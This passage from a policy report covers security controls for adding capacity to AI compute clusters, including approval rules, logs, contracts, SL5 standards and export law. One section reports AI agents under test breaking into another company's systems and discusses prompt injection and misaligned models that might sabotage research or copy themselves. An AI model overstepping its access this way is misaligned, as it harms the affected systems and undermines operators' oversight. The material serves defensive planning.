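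A token shows only that the machine has a copy of it, so the operator should make each token work once, for one serial number, and expire quickly. Before signing, the certificate service should require a good attestation result and a matching entry in the purchase records. Two people should have to approve any change to this rule or any direct use of the key. Apple has a stricter rule, which requires several people to take part in every signing session.

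The two-person rule should also cover administrator keys and edits to the network plan, because certificates don't control every way into the cluster. On an InfiniBand backend, the subnet manager uses that plan to decide which partitions a node joins, so whoever edits it also helps decide which nodes are admitted. An administrator key that opens every node, like the one SemiAnalysis's testers found at a neocloud, would let its holder bypass both the certificates and the subnet manager.

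### How many approvers?

Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action. SPARTA, a catalogue of security measures for spacecraft, applies it to changes to system components. The organisation chooses which components the rule covers, and in a cluster the certificate service is an obvious candidate.

Suppose that each approver has a 1% chance of being compromised, either because they work for an attacker or because an attacker controls their account. If two named people must both approve, the chance that an attacker controls both is

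0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

If any one of ten people can approve, the attacker needs only one of them:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

If any two of the ten can approve, the operator is safe when nobody or exactly one person is compromised. The chance of a bad approval is therefore

1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 ≈ 0.43%.

This is about 43 times the risk with two named approvers, because ten people form 45 possible pairs. But someone in the larger group is usually available. The last column below assumes each approver is reachable half the time.

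| Rule | Chance that an attacker can approve | Chance of reaching enough approvers |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1% | 50% |
| Two named people | 0.01% | 25% |
| Any one of ten | 9.6% | 99.9% |
| Any two of ten | 0.43% | 98.9% |
| Any three of ten | 0.01% | 94.5% |

Requiring approval from any three of ten people is almost as safe as requiring it from two named people, and the operator is far more likely to reach enough approvers. It is a good rule for changes to the signing system, which should be rare. Any two of the ten may be enough to authorise a single node that failed a check.

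All these figures assume that approvers are compromised independently. In practice, they often share a login system, a laptop model and a help desk. If there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker takes over the shared login system and with it every account, the risk with two named approvers rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Adding more approvers barely reduces this risk. Separate hardware keys for signing in would help more, provided the help desk can't replace them on its own authority.

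Approvers also need independent evidence, because two honest people who look at the same falsified dashboard will make the same mistake. One could check the attestation result while the other compares the serial number with the purchase records. Thiergart and colleagues also reproduce NIST's advice to consider rotating the approval duty, which makes it harder for two people to arrange to approve each other's requests.

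### Emergency access and logs

NIST also warns in the same draft that a two-person rule can be risky when safety requires an immediate response. But most emergencies in a cluster, such as a coolant leak or a compromised node, require removing machines, which an engineer can do alone under the division of duties proposed above.

An organisation is more likely to need new machines quickly when a site fails and its services must move elsewhere. An emergency account that lets any one of ten engineers admit any node would bring the risk back to 9.6%, however strict the normal procedure is. The account should therefore be more restricted than the normal procedure. It could admit only spare nodes that have already passed their checks, expire after a few hours and alert the security team whenever someone uses it. The normal approvers would review those nodes the next day and return any they reject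 to quarantine.

Someone who misuses this access may also try to hide it. A tamper-evident log makes that harder by linking its entries in much the same way as a TPM links boot measurements:

new check value = hash(previous check value || new entry).

The toy hash from the measured-boot example triples the old value, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Entries of 12, 45 and 30 give check values of 12, 81 and 73. If someone later changes the first entry to 13, the last check value changes from 73 to 82. An administrator with full control of the log could recalculate every value, so the log system should regularly send the latest check value to a machine that only the auditors control.

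The chain exposes changes to old entries but not actions that nobody recorded, so auditors should also compare the log with delivery records and with the machines active on the network. If the operator has admitted 9,990 nodes and 9,991 are active on the backend, someone needs to find the extra one.

### Limits for automatic scaling

When automatic scaling only moves admitted nodes between users, it is a decision about assigning work, and the scheduler can make it within each team's quota. If the software can also rent machines, one request may combine all four decisions.

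The operator can approve software requests for new nodes in advance by setting limits. These should cover the permitted providers and machine types, the total number of nodes, the cost, the kinds of data the new nodes may handle, and how quickly nodes can be added. If the software can add 50 nodes an hour and staff take four hours to respond to an alert, about 200 nodes could join before anyone intervenes. The operator can reduce that number by lowering the rate or responding faster.

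Limits on how many nodes a program can request should apply to the total over a day or a week. Otherwise, a program that may request 50 nodes at a time can get 500 by making ten requests. Raising a limit should require the same approval as adding that capacity directly, since a person who can raise it alone can effectively approve new machines alone. If the checking server or its list of reference values is unavailable, the software should stop adding nodes.

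### May an AI agent request or admit machines?

Nanos and colleagues recount that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is evidence that workloads can act as insiders, because the agents started from a legitimate position inside OpenAI's research environment.

An AI agent can reasonably request capacity, since it may detect before its human supervisors do that a job will run out of memory or miss a deadline. It should have its own identity, so that its requests aren't logged as a person's, and its own quota, which any agents it starts should share.

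Admission is different, because an agent that can admit machines can give itself resources outside the operator's control. The agent may also be open to manipulation. Guo and Tomlinson describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A supplier's document or even a device name could contain such instructions. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves elsewhere, as a distinct insider threat. Their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat.

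Automatic admission can be acceptable when it uses a fixed rule to compare measurements with reference values, because the rule works the same way every time and engineers can test it beforehand. An agent's judgement is harder to test. Two agents built on the same model also shouldn't count as two approvers, because the same text could mislead both.

Agents could still read thousands of attestation logs, flag unusual nodes and prepare the evidence for human approvers. An agent could also have a veto, because requiring an extra approval can't make a bad admission more likely if the other approvers stay as careful as before. But agents should not hold join tokens or signing keys, change their own limits, or approve exceptions.

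Guo and Tomlinson recommend a technical mechanism that requires a person to give final approval for critical actions. Their example is putting a new model into service, but the same reasoning applies to granting an exception at admission. The certificate service itself has to enforce this requirement, because an agent that has the signing key can ignore a written policy.

### Frontier developers

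A frontier developer that runs its own cluster can make all four decisions internally. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the chief security officer or a site security manager accredit each high-security facility, which would give security staff a formal say before the developer connects the site. The developer can also remove a suspicious node without negotiating with another company.

The people who request capacity and the people who approve it usually answer to the same executives, who want the next model finished. Separation of duties is weak if one manager can instruct both groups. The head of security should therefore be able to take a disagreement to the board without going through the head of research.

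### Contracts with a neocloud

When a developer rents machines, the contract divides these decisions between two companies. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal machines. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, covers a wider range of cloud services.

| Power | OpenAI contract, 2025 | Meta contract, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the service | CoreWeave may make like-for-like substitutions that don't harm security or performance, but needs written consent to change a technical specification | CoreWeave may make changes and must make reasonable efforts to give notice |
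| Suspend the service | CoreWeave may do so only for a few listed reasons, such as legal orders, agreed outages and unpaid bills | CoreWeave may do so at its sole discretion to protect its network, among other reasons |
| Use subcontractors | OpenAI must approve them for core parts of the service, except for CoreWeave's affiliates | Meta must approve all of them |
| Access customer data | CoreWeave may do so only when the law requires it | CoreWeave may also do so to provide the service, and Meta can cut off access after a breach |

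CoreWeave's contract with Meta lets it suspend a customer whose machines threaten its network. Its contract with OpenAI doesn't list a suspected compromise as a reason for suspension, although separate security standards provide for suspension at OpenAI's request. If OpenAI's machines began attacking the network, CoreWeave might therefore need OpenAI's agreement to suspend them, though the security standards are unpublished and may contain a faster procedure.

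This arrangement protects OpenAI from a provider that might halt an expensive training run over a false alarm. It is reasonable on a fully separate cluster, where OpenAI would bear most of the harm, but less so on a network shared with other tenants. A better clause would let the provider isolate individual nodes immediately and require it to justify the decision within hours.

OpenAI also has the right to test the security of CoreWeave's systems. It must hand over the results, most of which then become CoreWeave's confidential information. If OpenAI found a flaw that affected other tenants, it would probably need CoreWeave's permission to warn them.

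OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave treats a request for stricter security than the current standards as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave can charge its costs plus a margin, or decline if the request is impracticable. A tenant that expects to need attestation of every node should therefore require it in the original contract. The main text of OpenAI's contract has no clause on admitting individual nodes.

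Smaller customers are unlikely to get the same terms. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion, which gives OpenAI unusual bargaining power. Nanos and colleagues report that security chiefs at newer AI labs are also gaining a place in negotiations with providers, and they criticise systems that let a provider's employees get privileged access to a tenant's logs without the tenant's permission. The provider's access system should block such access until the tenant approves it, because a contract clause can't stop an employee from logging in.

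### Public research centres

At many public research centres, a committee of scientists awards computing time to projects, while a funding body typically pays for the machine and the centre's technical staff connect and admit the nodes.

At public centres, the scientists who award computing time usually can't issue certificates, which is a useful separation of powers. But a committee that judges scientific merit may not know whether a project's data is safe on a particular group of nodes, so a data-protection or security officer should approve sensitive projects separately. The committee also shouldn't be the only body that can withdraw access, since it may meet only a few times a year.

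The technical team is likely to be the weak point. If a few administrators run the nodes, user accounts and logs, the committee's independence doesn't protect the cluster from any of them. A centre with too few staff to divide these duties could ask another department of its university to keep the audit log, or share approvers with a second centre.

### Does a security veto delay training?

The main objection to these controls is that waiting for approval leaves expensive machines idle. Suppose that 1,000 nodes with four accelerators each wait five days for a security review. The loss is

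1,000 × 4 × 5 × 24 = 480,000 accelerator-hours.

Managers have good reason to worry about this, and a security team that doesn't have to account for the cost may be too cautious.

The best response is to approve designs in advance. The security team reviews each server model once, along with its suppliers, firmware and place in the network. Nodes that match the approved design then go through automatic checks, and people review only the exceptions. If 1% of the nodes need the five-day review, the loss from reviews falls to 4,800 accelerator-hours. The design review needn't cause delay if it takes place during the months of planning before delivery.

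If reviewers miss a flaw in a pre-approved design, every matching node will have it. Suppliers also replace parts during shortages, and a series of small substitutions can turn an approved design into one that nobody reviewed. The approval should therefore name exact components and firmware versions, expire after a set period, and lapse immediately if researchers find a serious flaw. An operator that rents machines also needs notice of substitutions, including those the provider considers like-for-like.

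A provider rushed an unfinished InfiniBand cluster to SemiAnalysis's testers. An automatic check of the cluster's management key and partitions would have blocked the handover, probably causing a short delay. This single case is little evidence of how often such a veto would stop a real attack or delay a sound delivery.

Executives will sometimes want to overrule the security team, and they may be right if a missed deadline would do more harm than the flaw. A named executive who didn't request the capacity should make the decision, and should record the reason and an expiry date for the exception. Until the node passes its checks, the operator can restrict it to work that wouldn't cause serious harm if it leaked or came out wrong.

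## What security standards should new capacity meet?

An operator needs to know which attackers the finished cluster should withstand before it can decide how strictly to check new machines or what to demand from a landlord or chip maker. RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a scale for this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### RAND's five levels

Each security level (SL) names the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

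| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people working for years, with skills well ahead of anything public. The attackers have a budget of up to $1 billion and can use access that a state has built up over decades.

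RAND designed the levels around the theft of model weights, so a high level doesn't show that a cluster's chips calculate correctly. A level also describes a whole system, so if a developer at SL3 copies its weights to a rented site at SL2, a thief only has to get past the SL2 defenses. New capacity that will hold the weights therefore has to be at least as secure as the cluster it joins.

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few had begun some SL4 work and others were far behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the SL5 standard, and described the estimate as her own. Some developers may have progressed since then.

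### What the existing documents cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a service provider's controls. NIST publishes a large catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, with standard selections from it called the low, moderate and high baselines. An overlay adapts these controls to a particular kind of system.

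| Document | Scope | Force | New hardware and sites | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's security management | Voluntary, with certificates | Only those the company puts in scope | Anything specific to AI clusters |
| SOC 2 | A service provider's controls | Voluntary, with an auditor's report | Only those in the system the provider describes | Anything specific to AI clusters |
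| SP 800-234 | Supercomputers | Final guidance, no certificate | General controls, some adapted to supercomputers | Commercial AI clusters as a separate case |
| SP 800-239 | The computing side of AI data centres | Draft, voluntary outside government | Threats from firmware, suppliers and links between sites | A list of controls, and security for buildings, suppliers and staff |
| SL5 standard, version 0.1 | A developer's most sensitive models | Draft, voluntary | Detailed demands on chips, buildings and links | Most ordinary controls, and sharing with outside tenants |

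Procurement or export rules could make any of these documents binding.

A general security certificate is reasonable evidence that a provider has basic procedures, but the provider decides what it covers, so a company can truthfully advertise one that does not yet cover its newest site. Before renting there, a tenant should check that the certificate or report lists the building and the service.

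Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version of SP 800-234 in May 2026, a year after the draft. It starts from the moderate baseline and adds guidance to 60 controls. Many of its authors work at national laboratories and universities that run supercomputers, and they wanted guidance that operators could adopt without giving up much performance. It is therefore a good starting point for a public research centre, but a weaker fit for a cluster that holds a frontier model, because a moderate baseline is not meant for the most valuable targets.

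SP 800-239 is less useful as a purchasing requirement because it mainly describes threats and suggests broad measures. Guo and Tomlinson intend it as groundwork for later guidelines, and they acknowledge that AI data centres have no established security standards yet. In late August 2026, NIST still listed it as an initial public draft, and the comment period ran until 25 September. If it takes as long as SP 800-234 did, the final version will appear around July 2027. Guidelines with actual controls will come later, and operators will order a lot of hardware before then.

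### Two analyses of the gaps

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several NIST documents, with how a training cluster works. It concludes that the standards are sound for the environments they were designed for, but that none of them was designed for AI training.

Conventional security relies on inspecting traffic as it enters and leaves a network. In a training cluster, however, huge volumes of data move between accelerators over fast networks that have no points where an inspection device could sit. Checkpoints also need more protection than an ordinary auditor might expect. A checkpoint may look like a backup file, but it is also a portable copy of the model, so the Foundation wants operators to protect checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems.

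For now, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and documenting where accelerator networks need a substitute for a standard control. It also recommends that operators treat the management network as one of their most sensitive systems, which is consistent with the BMC attacks and SemiAnalysis's tests. However, the foundation's analysis covers only clusters with a single owner and a single tenant. Shared clusters have all the same gaps and additional ones, and the analysis offers little guidance on isolating customers from one another.

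*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, published by the policy institute IAPS, focuses more on attacks by states. It draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and singles out electromagnetic and power leaks, supply chain tampering, and the theft of model weights. It calls for governments to develop an AI data centre standard in phases, beginning with current best practice and ending with protection against the most capable states.

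IAPS suggested that NIST's Computer Security Division and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation write the US standard together. SP 800-239 has one author from each. But it leaves supply chains, one of the three problems that IAPS considers most neglected, to a separate, later effort.

Both organisations favour building on existing rules. The SL5 Task Force did this too, by writing its standard as an overlay on SP 800-53.

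### What SL5 would require of a new site

The Task Force released version 0.1 in March 2026. It covers only measures that take a long time to prepare and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

An SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. It contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks that hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defence still can't get the weights out fast enough for the theft to be useful.

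Thiergart and colleagues haven't set the limit, but an example shows what it could mean. Suppose that the weights take up one terabyte and that sending them out should take at least a year, or about 31.5 million seconds. The limit is then

10^12 bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 32,000 bytes per second.

At four bytes per token, this would allow about 8,000 tokens per second across all users. That may be enough for a developer's own researchers but is probably too little for a popular public service. A single GPU's backend connection in Meta's cluster, at 100 gigabytes per second, could carry the same weights in ten seconds.

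Such a limit therefore rules out the fast links that let several sites train one model. Under the SL5 draft, each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might prevent training across sites. They suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites could train separately and exchange updates by courier once a day.

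The building requirements come from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier without ordinary windows, and people enter through a small space between two interlocking doors. Shielding blocks electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. The draft sets a further 100 decibels of shielding for racks that process protected models, which reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, but leaves open whether racks need the full amount.

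Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. These rules would complicate the usual practice of opening a site in stages, because builders working on the next hall would need either a route that avoids the protected area or a cleared employee to escort them all day.

SL5 accelerators have to block their host server from reading protected memory, encrypt traffic between chips and resist physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory protection depends on the server's processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to defend against physical attacks. Developers might therefore be unable to buy SL5 accelerators today.

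### Which measures can wait?

The SL5 Task Force argues that developers have to begin now because some of these measures take years. If a developer gets only six months' warning that it will need these measures, any that take longer to put in place must already be under way. The largest sites take up to two years to build and then run for much longer, so a building designed in 2026 could still hold models in the 2030s.

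This argument is stronger for some measures than for others. The table is a judgement based on what each measure physically involves.

| Measure | Can an operator add it later? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval, logs, lists of permitted software | Yes | They need new software and procedures |
| Encryption between sites | Usually | Devices can go at each end, if they are fast enough |
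| Limit on data leaving an enclave | Partly | The device is simple, but every system that uses the weights has to move behind it |
| Shielded racks | Partly | They affect cooling, cabling and floor space |
| Vetted staff | Slowly | Some current staff may not pass, and replacements need training |
| Unbroken walls and room shielding | At high cost | The hall would have to close for building work |
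| Distance from public roads and neighbours | No | The site is fixed |
| Memory isolation and keys inside the accelerator | No, for chips already made | The maker has to design them in |

Circuits missing from a chip can't be added later, but operators replace chips every few years. A building without shielding can outlast several generations of accelerators, so an operator that can't yet get SL5 chips still has reason to design its next building for them.

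Buyers who want more secure chips have to approach the maker before it finishes the design. Even then, the Foundation for American Innovation points out, they have little leverage because so few companies make this hardware.

Software may also close some of the gaps. An attacker who controls the host server might combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. One remedy requires the chip maker to add new firmware features. Another merges operations into larger programs that the developer has checked for leaks in advance, which takes more work but avoids waiting for the chip maker.

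How hard it is to upgrade an existing building is uncertain. Thiergart and colleagues write that operators can't retrofit these capabilities at short notice. IAPS makes the weaker claim that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes necessary. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the US government to study which existing facilities it could upgrade. Until someone publishes such a study, there isn't enough evidence to claim that today's sites can never reach SL5.

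A developer also doesn't have to upgrade every site. It could move its most sensitive model to a small secure facility and use older clusters for other work. This would be practical for running a finished model, but training the next one may need more accelerators than the secure facility has. The lead-time argument is therefore strongest for large training sites.

### Is SL5 too expensive or too slow?

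Much of the case against SL5 comes from its supporters. Nevo, a co-author of RAND's report, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart considers government security clearances too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff aren't US citizens. She thinks dividing staff into groups that can't share information, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. She also doubts that leading engineers would move to remote data centres.

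SL5 might even keep developers from using their models normally. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could keep answering requests at SL5. The later draft allows internal use but no outside connections, so a commercial cluster couldn't meet it while serving customers over the internet. Even a company that pays for all this may be unable to vet some of its staff well enough. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are sufficient against the attackers they have in mind.

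A company also risks falling behind if it accepts these costs and its competitors don't. Nevo argues that competition discourages security spending, and that companies bear only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages a model. As an example, Nevo cites version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

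In reply, SL5's supporters propose to develop the security now and decide later whether to use it. Nevo suggests that the government first study feasibility, then fund small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large ones, and build full-scale facilities only if the pilots succeed. The pilots could handle sensitive government work in the meantime. They could also host a model whose importance became clear only after training.

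Nevo claims that preparing these options doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That is plausible for research and pilot sites, but an operator that shields a new building pays for it whether or not it ever needs the shielding. If shielding costs c during construction and r afterwards, including lost computing time, and the operator will need it with probability p, building it in is cheaper on average when

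c < p × r.

Suppose, using invented figures, that shielding costs $100 million to install during construction and $500 million to add later. Including it during construction is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 20%. The threshold is lower if a late upgrade would leave an important model exposed for a year.

For capacity that operators order now, the right standard depends on what it will hold.

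- A public research cluster with open datasets can reasonably use SP 800-234.
- A commercial cluster with competing tenants should start from NIST's high baseline and add tests of isolation, because a general certificate doesn't show that the barriers work.
- A site for frontier training needs those measures and a building that the developer could later bring up to SL5. Demanding full SL5 immediately would make little sense while suitable chips are unavailable and basic questions about staff and networks remain open.

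### Who could certify a cluster?

Accredited certification companies already issue ISO 27001 certificates, and accounting firms write SOC 2 reports, but NIST doesn't certify clusters against SP 800-234. The SL5 draft leaves accreditation to a developer's own security managers, so the developer would accredit itself. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this offers meaningful assurance compared with government approval. It probably offers much less, since those managers work for the developer, which needs the site to open.

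An independent engineer could measure a rack's shielding or confirm that a link has two encryption devices from different suppliers. It is much harder to show that the whole cluster would withstand a top-priority state operation, because commercial testers can't imitate one. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter in realistic exercises. This would be the most demanding test available, but many foreign tenants wouldn't want these agencies to break into their provider. Private certifiers could probably handle the lower levels, but SL4 and SL5 need a government's help.

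A one-time audit soon becomes outdated, whoever does it. By Epoch AI's estimates, capacity at the Abilene site roughly quadrupled between September 2025 and May 2026, so an auditor who had checked every machine there in September would have covered only about a quarter of the site's capacity by May. Repairs would also have changed some of the checked machines.

Some SOC 2 reports cover a period of several months instead of one date. These work better for a growing cluster because the auditor tests whether the operator followed its admission procedure throughout. But the report appears only after the period ends, so it doesn't cover machines added since then.

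Guo and Tomlinson criticise audits that rely on snapshots and call for automatic, real-time records. They focus mainly on data and models that change, but the same reasoning applies to hardware. They also want operators to build in continuous compliance checks from the start and let users see the results.

A certifier, like an internal security team, could approve node designs, the admission procedure, buildings and network links in advance. The certificate would then cover each new node that matched an approved design and passed the admission checks. The certifier would have to review a new building, a different network card or a link to another site before the certificate covered it.

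The operator could then publish the share of its active capacity that the certificate covers. To verify that figure, the certifier should repeat the internal auditors' comparison of the admission log with the active machines. Tenants could require in their contracts that their jobs run only on covered nodes.

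## What do laws now require when capacity is added?

In the United States, an operator with spare floor space and power can usually install another thousand accelerators without any authority examining the cluster's security. Several laws affect capacity additions, but they are usually triggered by factors such as a chip crossing a border, a new building, a new grid connection or a government customer, rather than by the cluster's growth.

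### The repealed duty to report clusters

For about fifteen months, the United States had a rule about large clusters as such. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, with its location and total computing power. The initial threshold covered machines in one data centre with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and a combined capacity of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold was roughly

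10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s.

The order required companies to report a cluster but not to get permission to build it. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected the weights, but a cluster report didn't have to describe security. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates has nearly 15 times the threshold capacity, can grow without a report of this kind.

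### Export licences

Outside the United States, export licensing is the requirement most likely to stop an operator from adding American accelerators. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), US rules already required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. The rules were less clear about Chinese companies renting these chips from data centres in third countries.

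*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers such rentals. It has been in force since 19 November 2026 and requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre gives, or will give, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. Computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops do, is exempt.

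The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750 accelerators. Newer GB200 accelerators are about 2.5 times as fast, so a little over four of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks would reach the limit.

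An operator can cross this limit without buying anything. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes. Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company, which then asks for 300 more. The operator would need a licence to provide them, even if it had installed all 800 a year earlier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the limit applies to the total across data centres that work as a single pool, so linking sites can also take an operator over it. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

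The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers smuggling more likely there. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved companies.

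Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about a prohibited use. These checks don't cover the cluster's security, so a data centre could pass them while its management controllers were open to the internet. This weakens the rule's control over who uses the chips, since someone who broke into an approved cluster could use them without appearing on any customer list.

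US export law used to come closer to a security review. Under the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which BIS created in 2024, a foreign data centre could get advance approval to receive chips without separate licences. Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security and accept inspections. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further and held approved sites to the US government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed both it and the programme.

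Part of the new rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such rentals, which suggests it once doubted that it already had this authority. Its power to license shipments of the chips themselves is less open to challenge.

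### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House had joined discussions on the chip measures but had not endorsed them.

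The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. People disagree about whether tracking is practical, but *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives told one of the bill's sponsors they could do it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that gives the department up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline, the requirement might not apply until late 2027. It would help show that a chip is still where the exporter said it would be, but it would not provide information about the chip's firmware or who else can access it.

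### Foreign equipment and federal customers

US restrictions on foreign equipment mainly affect operators that sell to the government. Section 889 of the 2019 defence act bars federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE and a few other Chinese companies, or contracting with companies that rely on such equipment. From December 2027, a later law will stop agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers. A cloud company with federal customers therefore has to check who made the network equipment at each new site. These laws ban particular makers, so a server from a permitted maker can comply even if its firmware has been tampered with.

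A cloud service used by US federal agencies normally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a government programme in which an independent assessor tests the service against NIST's security controls. After a significant change, such as a move into a new data centre, the provider has to notify the agencies that use the service, and they can reconsider their approval. This is the nearest US equivalent to a security check on expansion, but it covers only the service the government uses. A provider can keep that service in a separate part of its network and expand the rest without telling FedRAMP.

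A federal agency that leases land for a data centre can write security requirements into the lease. The Energy Department has offered several of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. President Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre permits mainly speeds up environmental reviews and sets no general security standard for clusters.

### Planning permission and the Texas pause

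In most places, a local authority decides whether a developer can build a data centre, and a utility or grid operator decides when the site can receive power. They consider land use, noise, water and electricity supply. A pause in either process can delay thousands of accelerators, as happened in Texas in 2026.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). ERCOT stopped approving power for data centres of 75 megawatts or more and postponed its first group study of large electricity users. On 21 September, Abbott halted environmental permits until ERCOT finished the audit.

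National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that Texas resumed only environmental permits in mid-November. Some news reports later gave the impression that the state had lifted the whole freeze. ERCOT had finished collecting information but had not finished its findings, which were due on 10 December, and there was no public sign by 28 November that it had resumed grid approvals. Incoming governor Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium after she takes office in January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

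National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) lists subsidies, power, water, community effects, and ownership as topics of the Texas audit, but not cybersecurity. The ownership records could help a tenant find out who controls a building, but they wouldn't show who can access its management network.

The pause also has large exemptions. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the pause doesn't apply to data centres under construction that already have approval to connect, to those that generate their own power, or to parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. An operator covered by any of these exemptions could keep adding nodes during the pause.

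UK planning policy favours growth. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) explains that English local authorities must give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and that developers can ask a government minister to decide instead of the local authority. Since October 2026, developers of "strategic" data centres can get help with a faster grid connection if they meet a set of voluntary tests, including environmental standards and investment in skills. The summary by Clark and colleagues mentions no security test, but the government could add one without new planning law.

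### The European Union

The EU's main cybersecurity law, NIS2, applies to companies that provide data-centre or cloud services. It is a directive, so each country puts it into national law and supervises the companies. Providers must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers and from buying and maintaining equipment, and give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. A provider that adds poorly checked nodes may therefore break the law, and a regulator can inspect the site or impose a fine. However, NIS2 doesn't require the regulator to approve the nodes in advance.

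NIS2's definition of a data-centre service excludes data centres that a company runs only for itself. A developer that trains models in its own data centre may therefore be exempt from these duties, even though a neocloud has to meet them.

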